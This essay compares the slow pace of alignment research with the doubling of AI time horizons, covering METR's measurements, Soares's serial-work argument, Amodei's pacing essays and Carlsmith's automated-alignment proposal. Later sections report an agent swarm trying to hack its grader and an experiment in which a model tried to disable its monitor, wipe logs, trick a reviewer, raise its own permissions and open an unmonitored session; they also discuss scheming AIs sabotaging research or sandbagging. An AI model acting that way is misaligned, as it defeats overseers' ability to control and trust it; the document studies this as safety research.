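# How long alignment research takes, compared with how fast AI capabilities double

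## Two rates of progress: research that takes years and capabilities that double in months

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Checking is hard because developers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of text and then on feedback, which produces billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The field's main programmes have so far taken years to produce usable tools. Over the same period, the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months. Researchers disagree about whether alignment work can go faster and how much time is left for it.

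Two research programmes supply much of the evidence. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. For example, a researcher might look for internal activity that accompanies false statements, then check whether it appears when the model reports that it followed its instructions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that how well developers can look inside a model partly determines whether they lose control of it.

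Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges, human or AI, supervise work they could not do or fully check themselves. Developers need these methods because they train models partly on ratings of the models' answers, and a rater who misses an error rewards it. In debate, one of the oldest proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner.

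### Calendar time and researcher-years

Calendar time is the months and years that pass, however many people are working. Researcher-years are the number of researchers multiplied by the years each works, so fifty people working for two years and ten people working for ten years both put in a hundred. Money buys researcher-years, but whether it also saves calendar time depends on how the work can be divided among researchers.

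Parallel work can be done by many people or machines at the same time, while serial work must be done in order because each step needs the result of the one before. Pregnancy is the stock example, since nine women can have nine babies in nine months but not one baby in one month. A reader raised it in reply to *A note about differential technological development*, a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

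In AI research the slow step is often a training run. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method stops a model from cheating on tests. The team trains a model for three weeks, examines it, and finds that the cheating has become rarer but harder to spot. It needs that result to decide what to change in the next run. With ten times the computing power, the team could run ten variants at once, but unless it can guess the useful variants in advance, it still has to wait for one run's results before designing the next.

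In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this property serial depth. More computing power lets researchers run more streams of experiments in parallel, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten a single stream. Trammell also describes a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so whether a piece of research is serial depends partly on the tools available.

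Suppose a research programme has a chain of steps that must be done in order and would take one researcher four years, plus 100 researcher-years of other work that anyone can do at any time. Eleven people would need about nine and a half years to finish. Twenty-six would need four years, with one on the chain and twenty-five on the rest, and 2,600 would also need four. Hiring shortens the programme a lot until there are 26 people, but has no effect on the finishing date after that. Much of the dispute about alignment is over how long its chain is, and nobody has a list of the steps.

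### What a time horizon measures

A widely used measure of AI capabilities is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that a computer could score, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by writing custom code for graphics chips, took eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, using more than 800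 attempts, and then had AI models try the same ones.

For the human time of a task METR generally takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. David Rein, one of the researchers, explained the choice to Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*: some people take far longer than others, and an ordinary average would let them dominate. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the probability that the model completes a task of human length t is

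P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the probability is one half.

The hours in METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take people. Readers often mistake them for the time an AI can work unattended, an interpretation METR rules out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it keeps its measurements. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

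The horizon tries to measure serial work rather than the total quantity of work. METR explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. This focus on serial work makes the horizon a better match for the alignment question than a count of problems solved.

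METR also bases its time horizons on people who have the right skills but know little about the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Even within the test tasks, the 50% success rate is an average of uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

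Automatic scoring misses much of what researchers do. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing tests is a large part of alignment research, so a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model could do that research unaided.

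### Counting the months left

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the leading time horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, though Rein told Filan that four months fitted better from 2024 on. The danger threshold is an assumed time horizon at which loss of human control becomes a serious possibility. Nobody has measured one, and there may be no single figure to find, since a model's goals and its access to other computers matter as well as its skill. Anyone who worries about a deadline is assuming some threshold all the same, and it is better to write it down:

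months left = doubling time × log2(danger threshold / present horizon)

The logarithm to base 2 counts how many doublings separate the present horizon from the threshold. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Present horizon | Danger threshold | Doubling time | Doublings left | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 320 hours | 5 months | 4 | 20 |
| 20 hours | 640 hours | 5 months | 5 | 25 |
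| 20 hours | 3,200 hours | 5 months | 7.3 | 37 |
| 20 hours | 320 hours | 10 months | 4 | 40 |

Raising the capability threshold for a dangerous system tenfold moves the deadline 17 months later, while a doubling time twice as long moves it 20 months later. A modest disagreement about the doubling time can therefore change the deadline more than a large disagreement about how capable a dangerous system would have to be.

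The doubling time is the less uncertain of the two measured inputs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or six months in the table's first row.

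Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. If a system becomes dangerous only when it is 80% reliable at tasks of the threshold length, reaching that point would take about 2.3 more doublings, or close to a year at five months each.

The formula also assumes that one doubling is much like the next. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the easier range could be wrong for the harder one. And if AI systems speed up the building of their successors, the doubling time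 will shrink and the formula will overestimate the number of months.

The answer may also be generous because METR publishes horizons for models that are already public. A developer may have a stronger model in testing, which would shorten the total by the months between that model's completion and its release.

### Dating a research programme

Alignment research has no equivalent of the time horizon. The best available substitute is to look at how long past programmes took to get from one recognisable point to another. Five stages of maturity serve for this:

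1. Idea stated. Someone publishes the method and explains how it would help, with or without a working version.
2. First demonstration. The method works on something, usually a small model or an artificial task.
3. Demonstration on a leading model. The method works on one of the most capable models of its day.
4. Test against simple alternatives. Researchers compare it with cheap methods that do the same job, such as asking the model a direct question.
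5. Use in decisions about a deployed model. A developer relies on the results when it decides whether or how to release a model, or what to change in it.

A programme can skip a stage or slip back. A developer can start using a method before anyone has made the fourth-stage comparison, which may show that an impressive method adds little. Third-stage results go out of date because newer models soon overtake a leading model. Reaching the fifth stage means only that somebody with a decision to make found the method worth consulting, and does not show that it is good enough for a system near the danger threshold.

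The elapsed time between two stages of research can be far longer than the necessary time, which is how long the work would have taken if it had waited only for its own earlier results. Suppose researchers state an idea in 2018 and demonstrate it on a leading model in 2024. If three people worked on it in their spare time, or none of them could afford the experiment, most of those six years were due to a lack of staff or money. As a rough test, most of the gap was spent waiting if a large, well-funded team could have done the 2024 work in 2019 with the tools available then.

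Some alignment research also has to wait for better models. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, since studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Another reader, replying to Soares, gave an older example from interpretability: people can't make sense of the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can make sense of most of those that deeper networks learn from a large collection of photographs. Researchers who started on the small networks could have worked for years without getting far.

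Waiting for better models is harder to plan for than waiting for people or chips, which a funder can pay for. Better models come from the same progress that shortens the time left, so capabilities keep doubling while a programme waits for them. Elapsed time can also understate how long the research takes, because a programme that has not reached the fifth stage is still unfinished.

### Four positions

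Of the four main positions, three concern how much calendar time alignment research needs, and one concerns how much is left. Soares thinks alignment probably requires a lot of work that must be done in sequence, so extra researchers cannot make up for lost years. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, now that there are models worth studying. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and looks to automated alignment research, in which AI systems do all or most of the work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), argues from data collected inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolated horizons imply, which would put the danger further off.

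## The case that alignment needs years that money cannot buy

Soares wrote his 2022 note to answer a defence he kept hearing from researchers whose work made AI systems both safer and more capable. They argued that such work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. Soares thought most of it did more harm than good. Gaining two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress is a good trade only if all alignment progress is interchangeable. The field may end up worse off if it gains work that many people could have done later but loses calendar time it cannot recover.

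### A thousand researcher-years

Soares illustrates the point with invented numbers. Suppose it takes 1,000 researcher-years to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 form four chains, each with 25 years of work that must be done in sequence.

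Four researchers can work on the four chains at the same time, which cuts the serial part from 100 years to 25, but no further. In those 25 years, 36 other people could finish the 900 researcher-years by each doing five of the five-year pieces in turn. A team of 4,000 would therefore finish no sooner than a team of 40.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the forty people would finish with a year to spare. Some capabilities research would get all 900 researcher-years of parallel work done, but would also bring AGI two years closer. AGI would then arrive after 24 years, with 996 of the 1,000 researcher-years complete. Soares calls losing those two years "a death sentence", because each of the four chains would still be a year short.

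The effect of losing the two years depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. In this model, the loss does no harm if AGI is 40 years away, and if it is 20 years away, the project was going to fail anyway. The loss turns success into failure only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, the loss would cause failure in one case out of fifteen. Even at those odds the trade is a bad one, because the extra parallel work never changes the outcome as long as forty people are available.

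The model also makes the harsh assumption that an unfinished chain is worthless. Researchers who are 24 years into a 25-year theory presumably know something useful. If partial understanding lowers the risk, each lost year raises it somewhat, with no sudden jump at year 25.

One of Soares's readers restated the argument with three stages that must be completed one after another. Each stage takes at least five years, because beyond a certain number of people, newcomers can only duplicate existing projects. In this version, if a project shortens the present stage from eight years to seven but also brings AGI forward from 16 years away to 14, it leaves too little time for the three stages, which need at least 15 years.

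### Which work has to wait

Soares thinks the most clearly serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and how they pursue goals. For example, someone who wants to give a system a particular goal needs to know what a goal consists of inside that system, and a thousand people working from a confused answer may all go wrong in the same way. He expects that reliably aiming a powerful system at any chosen task will take a lot of this work.

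Soares's clearest example of parallel work is the study of an AI system that already exists. With good enough tools for seeing inside it, many researchers could each investigate a different part of its behaviour and gradually work out how it thinks. Soares doubted that the tools would ever be that good. If they were, he could imagine most of the labour in alignment going into understanding the first such mind.

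Most present-day alignment work falls somewhere between these two. Soares's rule of thumb is that the closer a piece of work is to observing how current systems behave, the easier it is to divide among many people. Interpretability involves both kinds of work. As one reader pointed out, researchers first have to discover how to interpret a given type of network, and that step may be serial even if hundreds of people can apply the method afterwards.

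The argument also depends on capabilities research being less serial than alignment research. Another reader asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building AGI. If building AGI also required 25-year chains of serial work, researchers who did only the parallel part would hardly bring AGI closer, so their work would do little damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, had argued for such a difference nine years earlier. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected friendly AI ("FAI", roughly what people now call aligned AI) to require more mathematics and insight than unfriendly AI, which developers could cobble together from many separate pieces, using computing power to make up for poor understanding. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to the post, states the consequence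 that a faster economy should speed up AI more than safety research, which relies more on insights that build on one another. Yudkowsky therefore thought slower growth might be good news.

This was a judgement about two kinds of research that had hardly begun. A commenter defending the argument put the odds in its favour on this point at between two and four to one, and conceded that the point was a weak spot but thought the case for the opposite was weaker still. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, appears to reject the claim in an interview cited in an answer to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, a question thread from 2020.

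### The evidence from mathematics and physics

Soares draws on the history of science to argue that new concepts take calendar time to develop. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could have arrived at Einstein's general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without going away for several years to rework the basic ideas.

Soares also sees a slower pattern, in which a field grows up around concepts that are slightly wrong. The people who built the field are too used to those concepts to abandon them. Their students learn enough technique to see the confusion, and are young enough to try a completely different approach. He finds this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among other fields. If alignment has to go through this cycle three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join. By that standard, he thinks even the 25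 years in his model are fast.

A reader who had watched several academic fields develop gave similar figures. In this reader's experience, a demanding new field usually needs at least 30 to 40 years to mature. Alignment was 10 to 15 years old in 2023, which would leave at least another 15 to 30 years. The reader knew of no case where anyone had sped up the process.

Soares's historical examples involved more collaboration than he suggests. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915 and got much of the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and Grothendieck had collaborators too. A good collaborator can speed up serial work without splitting it into parallel parts. Soares also chose famous cases of deep conceptual work, which tell us little about how often important problems require it. One reader proposed the fairer test of listing important discoveries and then checking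 how people made each one. All the examples also predate AI systems that can prove long-open conjectures, although proving a conjecture is a different task from finding the concepts needed to state it.

People working on a problem can badly misjudge how much of it is left. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Nobody should be confident that alignment needs 25 more years or only two.

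### Few calendar years at the brink

Many researchers accept that time will be short but expect a rush of effort to make up for it. Soares answers them in an imaginary dialogue with a conscientious capabilities researcher, who says that alignment is hard partly because there is no artificial mind to study yet. The researcher argues that building more capable systems now, and stopping just before they become dangerous, would provide one.

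Soares replies that little time will remain once anyone reaches the brink, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time and AI researchers publish most of their important insights. He also expects weak computer security to let secrets out, and some people to be too excited to stop. The researcher grants that there may be few calendar years left but expects a great many researcher-years, because once people have a misaligned system in front of them, the best scientists will want to work on the problem, the public will take it seriously, and there will be money in solving it.

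Soares doubts that people would respond so sensibly. Even if they did, he says, the plan would work only if alignment needed little serial work. In his toy model, suppose the brink comes five years before the deadline and nobody has started on the four chains. A million new recruits could finish the 900 researcher-years of parallel work by the deadline, since each piece takes five years, but each chain would still need another 20 years.

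This reply is strongest against a plan to put off the conceptual work until advanced AI is close. It is weaker if the chains of research can't start without an advanced system to study, which is close to what Amodei believes about the research of 2023. Soares accepts that studying a real system helps, but he thinks much theoretical work can start without one. He is therefore more tolerant of agent foundations, the mathematical study of having goals and making decisions, even though a breakthrough there might also advance capabilities.

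### Is alignment still at the stage of finding concepts?

Soares may have taken his examples from the wrong kind of work. Vendrov, in *All of Ivan Vendrov's Comments + Replies*, observed that they were all mathematical or theoretical, and called such work "almost uniquely serial among human activities". Engineering work is usually much easier to divide among people, as the fast technical progress of wartime suggests.

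Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence, because nobody yet knew even in principle what aligning an AGI would involve. He agreed that once someone had worked out how to do it, an enormous number of engineers could help with building and improving it.

Vendrov and Bensinger agree about engineering but differ over whether alignment has become an engineering problem. The wartime comparison doesn't settle that. Crash programmes start from a known principle, and many of them still fail. One reader recalled cases where brilliant people had solved a problem by working on it together. Another replied with two counterexamples, Project Orion, an American plan for a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Engineering also has serial steps. Nuclear engineers built reasonably safe reactors only after thousands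 of people had spent years learning from earlier ones, including those that melted down.

Vendrov also argued that it makes sense for funders to put serial work first only if someone can tell which work is serial and assign people to it. That knowledge may come from ordinary parallel research, as when many small experiments reveal which theoretical question matters. When Bensinger questioned this, Vendrov clarified that without that knowledge, the case for favouring serial-looking work gets weaker but does not disappear.

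Several readers doubted that alignment needs a theory at all. One found Soares convincing if success meant a complete theory, but suggested that it might be enough to have methods that work on systems up to a certain level, without anyone fully understanding why. The history of analysis, one of Soares's own examples, gives this some support. Mathematicians and astronomers used the calculus of Newton and Leibniz successfully for more than a century before anyone soundly defined its basic concepts.

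The reader called the goal "alignment escape velocity". Developers would use today's aligned systems to help extend alignment methods to the next, more capable systems, and would build those only when the methods were ready. This would replace one long sequence of research with many short ones. If the leading time horizon doubles every five months, and a set of methods stays reliable over two doublings, researchers have ten months in each round to renew them. If any round takes longer, developers have to wait or go ahead without methods they can trust. The reader acknowledged that the plan would probably require an agreement not to build systems that nobody knew how to align.

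Mistakes in calculus could also be found and corrected, which may not be true of alignment. An astronomer who miscalculated an orbit could see that the planet was not where the calculation had put it, and try again. If an AI system is powerful enough to escape human control, researchers might not get a chance to correct their first serious error.

Another reader complained that Soares wanted a standard of safety that nobody needed to meet, and that mathematical proofs of alignment would not get beyond toy problems. Someone in the thread replied that avoiding catastrophe was already the whole aim. Theorists use mathematics on simpler questions, hoping to understand how alignment could work, and don't expect to prove that a given system is aligned.

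### Researchers who do not stack

In 2023 Soares gave another reason why more people would not save much time. He thought that alignment researchers did not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with the skill and vision to lead research set off in a new direction, and Soares had tried several times to get research leaders to work in one direction and failed. Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's did not help each other, and adding John Wentworth, another independent-minded theorist, sped up neither. Soares guessed that assistants and a few like-minded colleagues could make a leading researcher about twice as fast.

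He did not blame anyone for this. The range of possible approaches is huge, and few people have an intuition that leads somewhere promising, so two such people will rarely want to go the same way. He thinks new fields often start like this, with later generations following whichever pioneers turned out to be right. This resembles his view of history, in which figures such as Napoleon and Steve Jobs were irreplaceable. One reader objected that historians dispute this emphasis on great individuals.

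Other readers suspected that the habits of a small community caused the trouble. Universities push researchers to build on published work, because journals reject papers that merely reinvent something. The online forums where many alignment theorists wrote had no such rule, and one reader thought they rewarded people for devising their own versions of existing ideas. If so, better institutions could recover some of the lost time.

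The field may also have been too small for Soares's attempts to provide much evidence. A reader with experience of academia guessed that even among competent people interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 would see a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive. If the rate is one in 500, then ten newcomers and five established leaders, who form 50 newcomer-leader pairs, have about a 10% chance of even one good match. A field of 300 people has 44,850 pairs, and about 90 of them would be good matches. Stacking could therefore be rare in a tiny field and fairly common in one of a few hundred people, provided that they can find one another.

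Newcomers can also benefit from earlier researchers without joining them. They can read about the approaches that others have tried, and so avoid spending years on one that doesn't work.

### What more approaches can buy

Soares added a toy model, which he called crappy, in which every leading researcher's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Pursuing a hundred approaches at once would then take 30 years, the same as pursuing one. Several readers objected that real research times vary, so with many attempts under way, somebody might get lucky and succeed early.

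How much this helps depends on how the times vary. One reader proposed an exponential distribution, in which an approach has the same chance of succeeding in any given month, however long it has been running. With a mean of 30 years, the probability that a single approach is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). The probability that n independent approaches are all unfinished is that number multiplied by itself n times:

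P(no success by year t) = e^(−nt/30)

This is again an exponential distribution, now with a mean of 30/n years. With ten approaches, the first success should come after three years on average. As the reader noted, that is as fast as having everyone work together perfectly on one project.

But the assumption behind this result is hard to believe. If the chance of success is the same every month, a researcher who has spent 20 years on an approach is no closer to finishing than one who started today. The model therefore leaves out Soares's worry, which is that some of the work has to happen in order. With a hundred approaches, the expected wait would be less than four months, which is shorter than many single experiments.

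Another reader suggested a compromise, in which every approach needs some minimum time plus a random amount of additional time. If the minimum is 10 years and the additional time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 years, the expected time to the first success among n independent approaches pursued in parallel is 10 + 20/n years.

| Number of approaches | Each takes exactly 30 years | Exponential, mean 30 years | 10-year minimum, then exponential with mean 20 |
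|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 30 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

In the compromise, going from one approach to ten saves 18 years, and going from ten to a hundred saves less than two. Extra money helps a lot at first and then hardly at all, much as in the four-year chain with 26 workers. With a deadline 12 years away, a single approach has about a 10% chance of meeting it, and ten approaches have about a 63% chance. With a deadline 10 years away, the chance is zero for any number of approaches.

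Many approaches will presumably never work. Several readers saw this as the best reason to fund a lot of them. If each has a 5% chance of being sound, 20 independent approaches give a 64% chance that at least one is. Funding more approaches makes an eventual solution more likely, but each sound approach still needs its minimum time.

All of these sums are optimistic because they assume that the approaches are independent. If a generation of researchers has learned the same mistaken concepts, as Soares fears, a hundred programmes may fail for the same reason. The sums also assume that everyone will recognise the first success when it comes. Recognising it could take years in alignment, because a method that makes a system safe can look the same in testing as one that teaches it to appear safe.

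### The case for many years of slowdown

One reader responded to Soares's pessimism by arguing that if alignment needs deep concepts that nobody can reach by experimenting on current systems, humanity is probably doomed, so researchers should bet that Soares is wrong and get on with the experiments. That may be sensible advice for someone choosing a research project, but governments and AI companies also have the option of delaying the deadline.

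In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of six people who wrote the proposal, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower development carried out in the open. Kokotajlo believes that alignment is probably solvable given enough time, but not on the present course, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

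The group restated its view on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing, which said that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the group that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. It has considered the AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, but finds them vague.

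This is the judgement of experienced forecasters. Lifland does not list the remaining research steps or say how long each would take, so "many years" is no better founded than Soares's 25. The estimate also depends on a demanding standard, and a government willing to accept moderate risk, or to act on moderate confidence, might settle for a much shorter delay.

The AI Futures Project and Soares both think alignment needs more calendar time, but they may differ a good deal over how much. A delay until 2040 would provide about 14 years, which in Soares's toy model is still 11 years too short for chains that started in 2026. If ten approaches each took a minimum of 10 years, plus additional time that followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, the chance that at least one would succeed by 2040 would be about 86%. Whether the delay would be enough depends on the minimum, which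 nobody has measured.

A slowdown of many years would probably need an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland reads Amodei as hoping to make the risk very small mainly through a slowdown within the United States, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. The group estimates that the waiting periods Amodei proposes for new models would gain only months. It would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Alignment researchers would then have only as much time as the American lead and those efforts provided.

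## The case that a short time with capable models can do most of the work

The American lead over China would help very little with a chain of research that takes 25 years. It would help more if researchers learned much faster once they had capable models to study, or if AI systems could do the research themselves at many times human speed. Amodei argues for the first possibility, and Carlsmith, writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic, argues for the second.

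### Why 2023 was too early

When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. That year's models could not coherently carry out a long task by choosing one action after another, and they were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Researchers who wanted to find out why a model deceives its developers, and whether a change in training stops it, had no deceptive model to study. This is the point of Amodei's comparison with bacteria, which lack what a psychologist wants to study, however long the experiments go on.

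By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. In that incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. But researchers can learn from models that misbehave like this, and he calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

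Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes an Anthropic experiment of the kind Amodei seems to have in mind. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. They then asked it to write a hard mathematical proof while a monitor checked for one particular cheat. When the model could not find an honest solution, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. After an automatic reviewer blocked those commands, the model tried to trick the reviewer into approving them, to edit its own permissions, and to start a second session that it believed was unmonitored. It tried to get around the controls in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the version from before this training.

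With figures like these, researchers can change the training and see whether the attempts become rarer. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, nobody could have run this experiment then. If developers had paused for a year in 2023 and then resumed at the same speed, the experiment would have happened a year later, and researchers would have had an extra year with the 2023 models but no extra time with the 2026 models.

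This argument is convenient for anyone who was building AI in 2023, and it applies only to research that needs a capable model. Soares's theorists could have used the year, because the mathematics of goals does not depend on what chatbots can do.

The comparison with bacteria may also apply to the models of 2026 when developers look back from 2029. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that it is often hard to tell whether findings about less capable systems carry over to more powerful ones. Amodei's argument works only if today's models misbehave for some of the same reasons that a dangerous model would.

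### What researchers would do with a year or two

According to Ball, Amodei expects extra time to help in four areas. One is "operational excellence", which includes monitoring models, isolating them from other computers, and fixing faults in their training environments and data. The others are training models to behave well, interpretability, and a wider range of tests. He hopes interpretability will work almost like a brain scan. The tests matter because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems. In his November essay, Amodei adds that safety depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

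Much of this work is easy to divide among people. A hundred engineers can repair a hundred training environments at once. Soares would presumably agree, but he and Amodei differ over whether such work is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view "the operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

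A short delay could still do a lot of good if the easiest discoveries come first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith expects such early gains and works out how large they must be to justify a delay. The average person alive today has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, every year of delay prolongs them. The delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks researchers could quite easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

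Amodei's claim is much stronger. On Carlsmith's figures, reducing the risk from 20% to 19% would justify a year's delay, but that is not a great reduction.

### AI systems as researchers

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries that AI systems will speed up capabilities research, and that the better systems it produces will speed it up further. People are few, and slow compared with advanced AI. If making each new system safe still depends on them, they will run out of time unless somebody holds capabilities back a great deal. Carlsmith doubts the world will manage a long pause, and so wants AI systems to work on safety too.

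The aim is to first build an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then use its help to align superintelligence. Carlsmith calls such an AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), borrowing the term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

Carlsmith argues that if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP and do it with the MVP's help. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an MVP, and weaker systems probably would too, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People may also be able to build an MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence by themselves.

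This shows only that the route exists. Building a helper can take longer than doing the job, as it would if someone invented a robot to fold their laundry, which is Carlsmith's example. Getting help makes sense when a task is hard to do alone, the helper would make a big difference, and the helper is much easier to build than the task is to do. Carlsmith thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions. A sceptic could reply that nearly all the difficulty lies in building an AI researcher that people can trust. Carlsmith doubts this, because superintelligence would bring extra problems.

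Faster thinking could shorten alignment research even where hiring more people would not. In Soares's toy model, a team of 4,000 finishes no sooner than a team of 40. But a researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes each step in the chain of steps sooner. The time saved depends on how much of the chain is thinking and how much is waiting for training runs and other experiments. If nine-tenths of the 25 years is thinking, AI researchers who think ten times as fast as people would finish in four years and nine months, and at a hundred times human speed they would need about two years and nine months. If half of the 25 years is waiting, the research would take at least twelve and a half years, however fast the researchers think.

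Even the thinking may speed up less than the calculation implies, because the calculation assumes that the AI is good enough to have the ideas that the chain needs. An AI that reasons from a mistaken concept will just reach the wrong answer sooner if it works faster.

### When AI researchers would be good enough to rely on

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of expert alignment research as well. Such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Somebody should therefore have a suitable AI for some period before humans lose control, but that period may be short. Developers would also have to get it to do the research. Alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and adapting an AI to any particular job takes a lot of tedious engineering.

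Trusting AIs to do this research is harder, because a scheming AI, one that pursues power while hiding its intentions, could sabotage its results or pretend to be less able than it is. In 2025 Carlsmith thought the models of the day were very unlikely to be scheming, and hoped that if progress was fast, the first AIs capable of alignment research would resemble them. This is less reassuring given that some models try to disable their monitors, although cheating on one task is different from following a long-term plan.

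Carlsmith sees three options. Developers might use AI systems that have no long-term goals, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary measure, they might use AI systems that could be scheming, but only for research that people can check thoroughly. Carlsmith considers this last option frightening and would rather hold capabilities back.

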